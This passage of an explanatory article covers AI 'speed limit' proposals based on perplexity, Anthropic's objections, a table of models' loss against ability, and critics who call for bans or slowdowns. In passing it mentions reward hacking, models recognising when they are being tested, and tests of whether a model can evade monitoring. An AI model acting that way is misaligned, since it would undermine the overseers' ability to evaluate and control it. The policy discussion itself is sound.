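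Altman and Brockman suggest using perplexity and other tests to decide when a model has reached a limit. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that he compared OpenAI's models using a version of Epoch AI's index that Anthropic maintains.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Ability score (higher is better) |
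|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three have almost the same loss but very different abilities, because reinforcement learning improved the later ones after pretraining. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

Kaplan also warns that companies could game the measure, and that a limit on pretraining would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which might make reward hacking and other misalignment worse. In Anthropic's automated tests, models with more pretraining had lower misalignment scores, although Kaplan cautions that models' growing ability to recognise tests makes these results harder to interpret. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports Anthropic's further concern that companies could spend the time at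 the limit finding better ways to train, then move ahead quickly when the limit rose.

Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity doesn't capture gains from reasoning and is hard to compare between companies. He defends it because progress in pretraining has repeatedly produced abilities that nobody was testing for. That is a good reason to track perplexity, but it also makes a safe limit hard to choose, since nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score. Kaplan would rather combine several checks, including tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, outside auditors based at the company, and a delay before internal use.

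### Would a slowdown hold?

Some critics think all these proposals are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control and has written a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders. A ban would prevent the most dangerous stage if governments could enforce it. From the other side, the AI entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objects that Amodei, who says a great deal about aligning AI, never discusses how to align the officials who would have the power to stop it.

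A ban and a slowdown would both be hard to enforce. Anthropic says it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that cheated could take the lead. Countries took decades to build the trust and inspection methods behind earlier arms treaties.

Even a successful slowdown might not feel slow. Under "Plan A", a proposal for the United States and China to agree on a slower and more reversible transition, only 8% of Americans would still be in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to the introduction to an interview about the plan (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).
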